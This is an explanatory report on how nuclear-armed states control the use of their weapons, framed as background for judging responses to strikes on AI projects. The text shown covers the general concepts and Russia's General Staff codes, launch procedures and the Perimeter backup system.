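# How Russia, China, Pakistan and India control the use of their nuclear weapons, and what this implies for strikes on AI projects

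## What nuclear use controls are and how outsiders know about them

Nuclear use controls are the devices, custody rules and procedures that determine whether a nuclear weapon can be used, on whose order and how fast. They are part of nuclear command and control, which *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) defines as the means by which a state manages, deploys and potentially releases its nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state needs such controls because soldiers have to deliver the weapons, but governments generally want only a few top leaders to decide whether to use them.

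Russia, China, Pakistan and India have each dealt with this problem differently. Their arrangements now also interest people who study AI rivalry, because a government considering an AI-related strike (a cyber, covert or physical attack meant to stop or slow a rival's AI development) has to ask what a nuclear-armed target might do in return. Knowing about the target's controls may help it judge this. How much it helps depends on what the controls can stop and how much outsiders really know about them.

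### From an order to a detonation

A brake is any device, custody rule or procedure that stops or slows the use of a nuclear weapon. Following one weapon from its store to its target is the simplest way to see where brakes can act. The American sequence is a useful guide because the United States has published a good deal about the later steps, although other states' arrangements differ.

Some controls apply before anyone gives an order. Custody means physical possession of warheads and responsibility for guarding and handling them. The unit with custody may not be the one that fires the missile. If a state keeps its warheads de-mated, meaning stored apart from the missile or aircraft, a missile crew that decided to fire on its own would have no warhead to send. The custodians would first have to release one, and technicians would have to transport it and mate it (join it) to the missile.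 These steps take time, and an adversary may notice them.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons. Staff turn the decision into a message with an authorisation code, which proves that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. The crew then checks the code, a step called authentication. By itself, this check is only a rule, and a crew with a complete and unlocked missile could break it.

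Locks on the launcher or the weapon make the rule physically hard to break. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, describes the lock on the launcher as "system coded control", which means that crews of land-based and submarine missiles need a code from outside before they can launch. An unblocking code releases the technical locks on a missile or its launch equipment. It differs from an authorisation code, which convinces people that an order is authorised, though a single message may carry both.

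The best-known lock on a nuclear weapon is the American permissive action link (PAL), which keeps anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. It can be part of the weapon or of equipment attached to it. With a PAL, soldiers can guard and move a weapon that they cannot set off. Other governments have not always wanted PALs. Britain declined them and relied on the professionalism of its forces, and Pakistan feared they would contain hidden technology that would disable its weapons, as Arceneaux recounts.

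A few controls still act after launch. Modern American safety rules call for two independent switches, called stronglinks, that keep electrical energy away from the parts that start the explosion. One lets energy through only when it receives a pattern of pulses that a person has to enter and that the weapon does not store. The other lets energy through when sensors register the motion of a real flight. A warhead in a lorry crash should meet neither condition.

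The two-person rule applies at every stage, so no one may handle or launch a weapon alone. The American version requires at least two screened people who know the task and can each detect a wrong or unauthorised act. According to the physicist Zia Mian in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, this screening disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of cleared US military personnel every year between 1975 and 1990, for reasons that included drugs, alcohol, serious crime and negligence.

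### Negative and positive control

Negative control is the assurance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon without a valid order. Positive control is the assurance that the forces do use it when a valid order comes. American insiders call this pair of requirements the "always/never rule". The US Department of Defense, however, uses "positive control" to mean secure physical control of a weapon, which is closer to negative control as defined here. Arceneaux (2015) also noted in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that writers had given the two terms several meanings.

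Positive control requires, according to Mian, early warning, procedures for assessing an attack, command centres, communications and armed units that are ready to act. If one of these fails, a valid order may not be carried out. Military planners worry most about decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order nuclear use.

Strengthening one kind of control can weaken the other, and Arceneaux gives two examples in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*. A state that fears decapitation might keep its weapons fully assembled so that they are ready at short notice, but this leaves fewer safeguards against an unwanted launch. A state more worried about accidents or disobedience might keep its weapons in pieces so that lower-level commanders cannot fire on their own. It then needs longer to prepare a response, and an enemy may destroy the arsenal first. Predelegation,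 which is permission given in advance for subordinates to use weapons under stated conditions, protects the ability to retaliate if the capital is gone, but it also reduces the number of people who have to agree before a weapon is launched.

Governments can ease this trade-off. Protected command posts and communications that survive an attack let leaders keep the decision to themselves for longer. They are expensive. Mian puts American spending on strategic command, control and communications at almost $200 billion, and observes that dispersing the authority in advance is a cheaper defence against decapitation. Coded locks also help, because a government can move weapons out of storage to protect them and still hold the codes. It must then get the codes to the weapons in wartime, so it still depends on its communications.

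### Assertive, conditional and delegative control

The standard way of describing these choices comes from work that the American political scientist Peter Feaver published in 1992. Under assertive control, political leaders decide whether to use the weapons and keep them in central custody. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold the weapons and have some freedom to decide whether to use them. Real systems lie on a spectrum from one to the other.

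Arceneaux and Feaver later revised the scheme. They argued that military operators must fire the weapons, so every state that uses them has to delegate at some point, but states differ in when they do so. They therefore added a middle type, conditional control, under which command passes down as a crisis grows.

| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When lower units gain the ability to fire | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
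| Warheads and delivery systems in peacetime | De-mated and dispersed | Separate but close together | Mated |
| Coded locks | Extensive | Possible to bypass, if present | Few or none |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accident or unauthorised use |

Arceneaux and Feaver class China's and India's controls as assertive and Pakistan's as conditional, according to a 2026 summary in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security. Arceneaux classes Russia's as conditional. France during the Cold War is an example of delegative control. It gave its First Army the ability to use tactical nuclear weapons so that the Soviet Union could not count on winning even a limited fight.

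The scheme classifies control by who is able to use a weapon, regardless of who has the formal authority to do so. If a crew holds a complete, unlocked missile, control counts as delegative even if the crew's standing orders forbid it to fire.

The main danger of conditional control comes from the shift between peacetime and crisis. A state with this kind of control looks careful in peacetime, but as tension rises it begins alerting, which means raising the readiness of its nuclear forces, for example by dispersing launchers or mating warheads with delivery systems. It may do this only for protection, but an adversary that sees weapons coming out of storage cannot be sure of the reason and may decide to strike before the work is finished. Military officers also gain influence over nuclear operations just when political leaders are trying to calm the crisis and know least about the other side's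 intentions.

The labels also go out of date. The 2026 article in South Asian Voices argues that recent Indian and Chinese deployments no longer fit the assertive type. It proposes a hybrid, in which leaders keep political authority while some units, such as missile submarines, gain the physical ability to fire. This may not need a new category, since Feaver's spectrum already allowed for mixtures. Either way, a country may control most of its weapons tightly and a few more loosely, and a single label will hide the difference.

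### Four failures that brakes may address

An accident, unauthorised use, an authorised launch based on a false warning, and a deliberate order call for different remedies, but discussions of nuclear safety often fail to distinguish them.

Accidental launches and detonations result from mishandling, poor design or other unintended causes. The remedies are mostly engineering. American criteria limit the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each credible accident. Besides the stronglinks, American designers use "weaklinks", parts that are needed for detonation and fail early in a fire or crash, which disables the weapon.

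Unauthorised use means that the people who hold a weapon fire it without a valid order. The obvious case is a rogue officer. Arceneaux adds a less sinister one, in which a commander about to be overrun fires without asking because the enemy would otherwise capture or destroy the weapon. Separate custody, PALs and the two-person rule all make unauthorised use harder, unless someone has already released the warheads and codes.

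A false warning is harder to guard against. Sensors or analysts report an attack that is not happening, and the leaders believe the report and order a launch. Because the order is valid, the crews can authenticate it and the codes unlock the weapons. The only safeguards are better information, for example from a second type of sensor, and more time, for example because warheads take hours to mount on missiles. Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land, removes most of that time. Chinese texts call the practice "early warning counterstrike".

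A deliberate order is one given by a leader who understands the situation and wants the weapons used. Locks and codes don't stop such an order, because part of their purpose is to let it be carried out. Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems can delay it, and requiring several officials to take part may give one of them a chance to object. Otherwise, restraint has to come from the leader's own view of the consequences. Nuclear retaliation that a government chooses counts as a deliberate order, whatever provoked it.

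Official American texts state this limit openly. One of the Department of Defense's four surety standards requires measures to prevent the deliberate arming or launching of weapons, "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". In this standard, "prevent" means to minimise the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. US Air Force doctrine likewise presents PALs and the two-person concept as protection against accidental or unauthorised use, and does not claim that they protect against bad decisions.

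### How outsiders know, and how well

States keep the details of their controls secret because an enemy who knew where the codes were, or which people could send them, would know what to attack. Outsiders rely on four main kinds of evidence, all of them incomplete.

Official texts are most useful for showing who has formal authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine, for instance, gives this authority to a Political Council under the prime minister. It also mentions alternate chains of command for retaliation, from which Mian infers that someone else could give the order in some circumstances. But a published doctrine is partly a message to adversaries, and it rarely describes locks or codes. Even the United States, which publishes its general safety standards, classifies its instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons.

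Interviews with former officers and officials can reveal motives and habits that no document records. Arceneaux interviewed political and military figures from India and Pakistan, and the explanation given above for Pakistan's refusal of American PALs comes from a retired Pakistani brigadier, Feroz Hassan Khan. But such people have reasons to keep secrets and defend their service, and their memories may describe the system as it was ten or twenty years ago.

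Satellite images, which do not depend on a source's loyalties, show new silos, storage sites, roads and submarine piers, and a series of images can date the construction. They cannot show whether a sealed missile canister contains a warhead or whether a weapon has a coded lock.

Intelligence estimates are potentially the richest source because they may combine images with intercepted messages and human informants. Governments usually publish their conclusions without the evidence, so outsiders cannot check them. Research institutes explain their own estimates more fully, but they face the same gaps in evidence. According to South Asian Voices, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in 2026 that India may have deployed about 12 warheads on a submarine, a figure it gave with "considerable uncertainty". Much of the current argument about India's controls depends on whether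 that estimate is right.

When evidence runs out, analysts turn to inference. According to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), outsiders in most cases simply infer a state's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. This is reasonable as a first guess, but it invites circular argument. If an analyst concludes that a state keeps its weapons under tight control because it has promised not to use them first, the analyst cannot then cite the tight control as evidence that the promise is sincere. Theory can also mislead. Feaver built his framework largely by deduction, when reliable data on newer nuclear states were scarce, and he expected firm civilian control of the military to go with more delegation. Arceneaux compared India and Pakistan and found the opposite.

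Practice also differs from written procedure. Mian describes SAGE, an American air-defence warning and control system. Its designers could not specify every contingency in advance, and its operators soon developed unwritten work-arounds. A study that Mian quotes concludes that every nuclear command organisation gets round its official procedures to do its job, mostly by word of mouth, and that outsiders see this only in a war or a severe crisis. Real crises are therefore unusually valuable evidence, but few have occurred.

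Confidence should therefore vary by country. Former Soviet officers have described Russia's late Cold War system in some detail, but their knowledge of today's equipment is weaker. Indian and Pakistani officials have talked to foreign researchers and issued public statements about who is in charge, but outsiders cannot inspect the locks. China's controls are the hardest to assess. Scholars depend heavily on military texts and American government assessments, and Arceneaux can say only that Chinese weapons "likely" carry technical devices against unauthorised use, which China either developed itself or obtained with Russian help.

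## The Russian General Staff and the codes that unblock missiles

Russia's General Staff plans military operations and passes the leadership's orders to the forces. It holds the codes that unblock Russia's strategic missiles, and outsiders have argued since the early 1990s about whether it could use the codes without the president. Before these codes existed, the Soviet Union guarded against unauthorized use more simply, by keeping warheads away from the soldiers who would fire them.

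### From storage sites to silos

The first Soviet weapons were stored as components that specialised crews had to assemble. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the nuclear industry did this work for about a decade and released weapons to the armed forces only when necessary. A release apparently required a joint decision by political and military leaders. In 1958 the government gave the job to a new part of the Ministry of Defence, the 12th Main Directorate, which still does it.

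The new custodian at first kept the old routine. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If an order came, the directorate's staff would take a warhead out of storage, move it to an agreed point and attach it to the missile, or load a bomb onto an aircraft. Naval weapons were an exception, because the crew took custody once a torpedo or missile was aboard. Soviet bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons, and by all indications carried them in flight only for nuclear tests.

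Orders travelled over ordinary military cable and radio. Each order carried an authorisation code, which the unit checked against one the General Staff had distributed in advance. The weapons had no locks comparable to PALs, so separate custody was the main physical barrier to unauthorised use.

Silo missiles ended this arrangement for much of the strategic force. From the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles that could wait in silos at high readiness. Keeping their warheads in a depot would have removed that advantage, so the directorate's units installed the warhead in the silo and handed the complete weapon to the missile crew. Two armed UR-100 missiles exploded in 1967, early in the deployment. To prevent such accidents, the Soviet Union introduced procedures that allowed a warhead to be installed only after the missile was in the silo and fully fueled.

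The crews now had custody of complete weapons, and the launch order still reached them over general-purpose military links. Soviet planners paid little attention to this in the 1960s because they assumed they would have time in a crisis to raise readiness, send the orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

Rival Soviet design bureaus were promoting different missiles, and each defended its own with a different theory of how the country would use them. A high-level commission settled the dispute by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb a first strike and then retaliate with its surviving weapons. This policy required hardened silos and a way to transmit orders while nuclear weapons were destroying command posts and cables. The Soviet Union therefore built a dedicated command system with automated links and several backup channels. Because warheads now sat permanently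 on the missiles, the system also had to prevent unauthorised launch, which storing the warheads separately had done before.

The designers studied how many people should take part in the decision. They required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's source for this requirement is a 2002 interview, and the finished system may not have met it.

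Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Russian command systems at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that tactical (shorter-range) weapons built before the early 1980s had no permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent a weapon from being used without a code. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), he considered these weapons the worst protected part of the arsenal.

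### How a launch order travels

Public knowledge of the launch procedure comes from a few writers who relied on one another. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, gives a detailed sequence. It warns that there was almost no information about the Russian command system, and it draws mostly on Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on command links. Podvig's 2025 paper also cites Yarynich at most of the crucial points. When these accounts agree, they may be repeating the same source. They describe the late Soviet system, and Podvig thinks Russia's system still works in basically the same way.

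In a surprise attack, satellites or radars would detect the missiles first. The early-warning command centre would send an alarm to the air defence command post and the General Staff's central command post, with a category such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Duty officers would then judge whether the alarm was credible, for instance from the satellite picture, although the largest alarms may go to the top leaders automatically. Terminals called Krokus would show senior officers the scale of the apparent attack and the area the warheads were due to hit.

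If the alarm seemed valid, the General Staff's duty officer would contact the leaders through Kavkaz, a secure network that sets up a conference call. The president joins through the Cheget, a portable terminal better known as the nuclear briefcase. Analysts usually assume that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004), drawing on Yarynich's work, explains that Kavkaz is connected to Kazbek, a wider communications system that reaches everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. Podvig believes that all three officials would have to be on the call, but there is no reliable information about who must join it.

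In normal peacetime operation, Podvig writes, the combat systems are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders must first use their terminals to send a preliminary command, which connects the links of the network so that a launch order and its codes can pass through. The president's permission enters the system at this step. Because the preliminary command does not itself launch missiles, the leaders might send it fairly readily, and in a severe crisis they could send it before any warning of attack.

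Yarynich wrote instead of a "permission" and a "direct command", which Podvig treats together as the preliminary command. In one account of such a two-stage process, political leaders decide on the permission, and then the service commanders and the chief of the General Staff decide as military men whether to give the direct command. If that is right, the generals make their own decision after the president's.

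The General Staff would next wait for confirmation of an attack. According to the 2001 chapter, the order and codes could not go out until the early-warning system had produced a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radars to have detected the incoming missiles. In Podvig's later account, which follows Yarynich, confirmation would typically mean nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The leaders could still decline to respond, and might have dismissed a single missile or even a single explosion as an accident.

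If the president chose to fire, the General Staff's central command post would issue the launch order. The order contains an authorisation code, a code for the chosen mode of operation, and the unblocking codes. It goes down the chain of command and through many backup channels, including Perimeter, a system of rockets that broadcast launch orders in flight.

According to Blair, the General Staff can send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who then go through the launch procedure, or it can launch land-based missiles directly from its war rooms in the Moscow area, Chekhov, Penza and elsewhere, with no action by the missile crews. The General Staff can also re-aim every silo missile from these rooms in about ten seconds, through a computer network called Signal-A. Blair therefore regarded the 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop targeting each other's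 countries as cosmetic.

Remote launch strengthens positive control, since a crew that is dead, cut off or unwilling can't hold up the order. It also removes the last people who might notice a mistake. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates Russia's land-based strategic missiles. The order was to raise readiness, not to fire. Officers had been trained to follow such orders, but all except one of the command centres recognised this one as an error and didn't obey it.

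### Would Russia launch on warning?

Blair and Podvig disagree about how quickly this is meant to happen. Blair told Congress in 1997 that launch on warning was Russia's main option. He said the whole response had to fit into 15 minutes, with three or four minutes to detect the attack and another three or four for the leaders to decide. The Russian command had practised this in numerous exercises, and submarine crews had shown that they could fire from the pier within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving an order.

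On this account, the reason was Russia's weakness. According to Blair's paper for a US commission on missile threats, *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Russia typically had only two of its 26 ballistic missile submarines on patrol in the late 1990s. It could hide no more than one or two regiments of mobile missiles in the field, while about forty others kept their launchers in garages. The General Staff evidently feared that after a well-planned attack it could retaliate with perhaps only tens of weapons.

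Podvig argues that the Soviet Union considered and rejected launch on warning. Its radars were on its own territory and would have detected incoming missiles late, and the satellites it later added gave leaders little more time to decide. Soviet planners also thought they could withstand heavy losses. In one document, they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the planners moved towards "launch from under attack", in which missiles are launched after the first enemy warheads explode but while others are still arriving. The command system would have allowed a launch on warning alone, but the leaders were not meant to depend on that option.

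Podvig and Blair disagree partly because they cover different periods. Podvig's evidence is mainly about the 1970s and 1980s, while Blair was describing a much weaker force in the 1990s. But Podvig's reading of the Soviet period also seems to have changed, since the 2001 chapter, from the book he edited, still called launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine.

Past false alarms partly support Podvig's view. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then several. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because the satellite picture showed nothing. Podvig thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, but there is no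 evidence that officers there considered acting on it, and they could at most have triggered the preliminary command.

Five years earlier, during a visit by a Communist Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East had run a training program that simulated a missile attack from China, without telling headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, a computer caused another false alarm by treating calibration data as a real American missile. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure. Operators knew that the equipment was unreliable and expected a real war to follow a long crisis, so they were inclined to doubt its warnings. During a war with the United States, the same operators might have found a false alarm easier to believe.

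The 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's nuclear doctrine list reliable data on an enemy launch as a condition for nuclear use, which implies that a launch on warning is possible. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and argues that basic operations have probably stayed the same because the factors behind the Soviet choice have not changed. But at least one factor, the accuracy of American missiles, has changed. Podvig attributes Soviet confidence in the 1970s to American missiles not yet being accurate enough for a disarming strike, whereas Blair names the accurate D-5 missile on American Trident submarines as a main source of Russian fear in the 1990s. Russia can probably launch on warning, but outsiders do not know whether it would normally do so.

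### Could the General Staff launch without the president?

The other dispute is about who can physically start an attack. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that the Russian and American militaries already had all the codes needed for an all-out strategic attack, contrary to the widespread belief that they must first obtain essential codes from their presidents. In his 1997 testimony he added that the General Staff had apparently shared custody of the Soviet codes with the KGB, the Soviet security service, until after the attempted coup of August 1991. Since then the General Staff alone had held them in peacetime. In his paper for the missile commission, he wrote that the General Staff could therefore begin a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities".

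If this is correct, law and procedure require the president's consent, but generals who acted without it would still have the codes needed to unblock the missiles.

*Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a CIA report leaked to The Washington Times, came to much the same view. According to the published extracts, the General Staff held all the unblocking codes, and political leaders probably could not carry out a strike without its cooperation or stop it from launching one on its own. The report also described the available information as "conflicting and incomplete". The Arms Control Association recorded that American and Russian officials, including both defence ministers, publicly rejected the concerns raised in 1997 by a leaked CIA report on Russian nuclear control. But they were responding to fears that Russia was losing control of its weapons, and their reassurance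 is compatible with the General Staff firmly holding the codes.

According to Blair's testimony, the Soviet Union developed and tested a link in the early 1980s that would have let the top political leaders launch some missiles at the push of a button, bypassing even the General Staff. It was meant to save a few minutes if American missiles in Europe threatened to kill the leadership. The link would have been unnecessary if the leaders could already launch by themselves, so it is further evidence that they could not.

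Accounts of the 1991 coup, when the plotters cut off President Gorbachev and his briefcase, conflict over whether the briefcase was essential to controlling nuclear weapons. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division that looked after the president's link, told prosecutors in testimony translated by Tsypkin that disconnecting the president's terminal disables the whole command system of the strategic forces. But Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who led the investigation, inferred from officers' testimony that the briefcase was not essential and that senior army and KGB generals had been in control. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, written soon after the Soviet collapse, reports Stepankov's conclusion and quotes an unnamed Western analyst as saying that most of the systems could be physically enabled without any authorisation. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the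 commission supervising the Soviet defence industry, also said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president.

Boldyrev and Maslyukov may both have been right if they were talking about different situations. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a reserve procedure for when an attack has killed or isolated the leader. The central command post or a reserve post can then launch with its own codes, but only if the equipment confirms that there is no contact with the leader, sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory, and the leader has given permission for such a strike in advance. A General Staff that can retaliate under these conditions has the codes, but that does not prove it could start a war when no explosion has occurred and nobody has given permission.

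Yarynich and Podvig give more weight than Blair to this gap between having the codes and being able to use them. They describe a network that will not pass a launch order until someone has sent the preliminary command, and Podvig says this command "positively requires" the national leadership's authorisation. Blair argues that the General Staff has everything it needs. Who is right depends on whether the General Staff's own technicians could send or bypass the preliminary command without a signal from a leader's Cheget. None of the three published a technical description that settles this.

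The rule about the "missile attack" signal has a similar weakness. If Russia struck first, the early-warning system would have no enemy missiles to detect, so staff at the central command post would have to manually generate the signal that releases the codes, on the joint orders of the president and the defence minister. The 2001 chapter presents this as a way of stopping a president from starting a nuclear war alone. It also means that people at the command post can produce the signal, and only procedure limits when they do so. Sabotage or a cyberattack would not set off a missile warning either, so a strategic nuclear reply to such an attack would also need a manual signal.

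There is good evidence that a Russian president cannot launch strategic missiles without the General Staff. Blair, the CIA report and the description of the launch sequence all agree, and it follows from the General Staff's control of the unblocking codes. Blair also claims that the General Staff can launch without the president. This is plausible, especially if the leaders have already sent the preliminary command in a crisis, but it remains unproved for normal peacetime. Nearly all the evidence is more than twenty years old.

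Podvig and Blair also differ over how many leaders must agree. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader had no authority to order a launch alone. Blair wrote that permission could come from the president, the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. If so, the chief of the General Staff could supply both the permission and the codes.

Control could also loosen at lower levels of command. According to Blair, Russia had plans to distribute the codes widely in a crisis, along with predelegated authority to launch. This fits Arceneaux's description of Russian control as conditional. According to the CIA report, command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces below the General Staff already had the technical ability to launch without permission. The report also estimated that someone with enough time could defeat any of the blocking devices, probably within days or weeks.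 Mutineers or thieves who held a weapon that long could therefore unblock it, but a crew that wanted to fire during a crisis lasting a few hours would not have time.

### Readiness and storage in 2026

Russia now keeps warheads on its silo missiles and on the missiles of submarines at sea at all times, but it keeps bombers' weapons off the aircraft in peacetime. The codes, the preliminary command and the people who have to agree to an order restrain the use of the missiles. Silo missiles can launch within minutes of a valid order. Bombers take longer because Russia would first have to load their weapons as part of alerting.

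Russia keeps most of its non-strategic warheads, which it would use at shorter ranges on a battlefield or at sea, in storage under the 12th Main Directorate. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that the handling of nuclear weapons was strictly separated from the work of the ordinary armed forces, and that none of the non-strategic weapons were deployed. The separation that restrained nuclear use in the 1950s therefore still applies to these weapons. Other countries could not infer much about Russia's intentions from a single warhead transport, because the directorate routinely moves many warheads between storage sites, mostly by rail.

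President Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and compared the plan to the American practice of keeping nuclear bombs in allied European countries. Russia had already adapted Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and supplied Iskander short-range missiles. Russian officials said that Russia would keep control of the warheads and the decision to use them. President Lukashenko of Belarus has since said several times that the warheads have arrived. Satellite images show a new fenced area at an arms depot near Asipovichy, but not whether it holds any warheads.

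If the arrangement works as Russia has described it, Russian custodians hold the warheads and Belarusian crews could deliver some of them. Belarus could not use a weapon unless Russia released it, and Russia might need Belarusian cooperation to use the aircraft and launchers those crews operate. In December 2025 Lukashenko announced the arrival of Oreshnik, a Russian intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Neither government has published technical details of the locks on these weapons. It is also unclear how long Russian custodians in Belarus would need to mate a warhead, though storing warheads close to the launchers could make this much faster than it is for weapons in central storage.

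## The Perimeter system

Russia's launch procedure depends on a few leaders and a central command post. An attack that destroyed them might leave many missiles intact but nobody to order their launch. The Soviet Union reserved the launch decision for its top leaders partly to prevent unauthorised use, but *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* points out that this centralisation could have made retaliation impossible.

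Soviet officials had reason to worry about decapitation, because they expected the United States to strike first. Nearly all the former officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said so. Satellite photographs strengthened this belief by showing that American silos had little overhead protection and stood close to each other and to their launch control centre. Soviet commanders concluded that the missiles in them were first-strike weapons.

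Perimeter is a backup system for sending a launch order to the missiles once the normal links are gone. People often call it the "Dead Hand", but *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) uses that name for the whole Soviet approach to retaliating after decapitation. Podvig says this approach also includes reserve command posts, other backup channels and rules for launching without the leaders. Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from using the two names interchangeably.

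### Rockets, bunkers and sensors

The best-known parts of Perimeter are its command rockets. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes by radio for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Silo missiles that receive the signal can launch without action by their crews. The Soviet Union first adapted the SS-17 and SS-20 missiles as command rockets, and later used the mobile SS-25. Podvig writes that later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

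A command post launches the rockets. Blair described a radio station in the Moscow region, probably in a bunker at Chekhov, with links to the General Staff. Its equipment detects nuclear explosions and any break in those links. It can then assemble a launch order with unblocking codes and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. The station needs only a small team on site. Yarynich visited such bunkers in the early 1980s. A 2012 tribute to him by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today describes them as deeply buried concrete spheres with a handful of duty officers.

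The Soviet Union also built a reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Its official name is Object 1335, and its code name was "Grot" (grotto). According to a chronology from a poster about the military unit there, published in translation by Podvig, engineers first proposed a post that could survive a direct nuclear hit in the second half of the 1970s, and construction began in 1982. Measurements had shown that radio waves pass unusually well through the rock. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel trying to send a signal out of the mountain, and eventually proved that it could be done. Podvig stresses that this is only one of many reserve posts, some of which are aircraft.

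### The test of 13 November 1984

Blair reconstructed the main known test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and checked key details with American officials. The General Staff began the exercise by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and, once in space, relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

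American intelligence tracked both missiles and saw nothing remarkable. Blair puts the launches 40 minutes apart, and Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives about the same interval. Blair also says the command rockets fly for 30 minutes, but does not explain why the SS-18 took longer than that to launch.

Sources disagree slightly about when Perimeter entered service. Hoffman writes that it went on combat duty in 1985, after Yarynich was assigned in 1984 to perfect the then-troubled system. Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* says it became operational twenty years after the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which implies 1984. Smith may be counting from the test and Hoffman from the formal start of duty.

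### What has to happen before the rockets fly

In the published accounts, the command rockets fly under the reserve procedure for retaliating without the leaders, in four steps:

1. The supreme commander activates the system in advance, probably together with the preliminary command.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory, from seismic signals and other effects.
3. Equipment at the post confirms that it has lost contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's central command post.
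4. The duty crew launches the command rockets.

The explosions and the loss of contact could come in either order. The accounts differ more seriously about who activates the system. Blair says the General Staff does, by sending a message that contains part of the unblocking codes and allows the radio station to work by itself. If he is right, the dispute about whether the generals can launch without the president also applies to Perimeter.

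The crew's role is also unclear. Blair mentions only "certain mechanical procedures", whereas Hoffman writes of officers who might make a doomsday decision. Podvig wrote in 2025 that outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators of a reserve post would have. A year later he argued that if the rule is to launch when a set of conditions is met, an officer who turns a key on seeing a red light adds little compared with a circuit that does the same thing.

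Podvig worries more about automation earlier on, when officers assess the early-warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command, because people may act automatically then too. But he gives a reassuring example, apparently the mistaken order of the mid-1970s, which all but one of the recipients recognised as an error. He identifies that order as a preliminary command. If it had been genuine, and Perimeter had existed by then, it could have given a reserve post the authority to retaliate.

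### The automatic version

The designers considered a version of Perimeter that needed no crew decision. Under the original plan, the supreme commander could activate it at the first signs of an attack. If its command post then received no order to stop by a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leaders were killed, while letting them cancel the launch if the alarm proved false.

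The planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop the process once it began. If a broken link had blocked a cancellation order, the system would have detected the same silence as if the leaders were dead. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, all indications are that the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in this form and that the command rockets launch only on a human order.

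The idea came up again in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department responsible for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig's post on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reproduces the passage and concludes that the Soviet Union never built such a system.

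In 2006 Podvig insisted that Perimeter had no automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that an automatic mode was technically possible in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not use it. He may be referring to the reserve command posts in one case and the rockets in the other. Either way, his evidence supports the view that Soviet leaders chose to keep people in the procedure, and a later government could choose differently.

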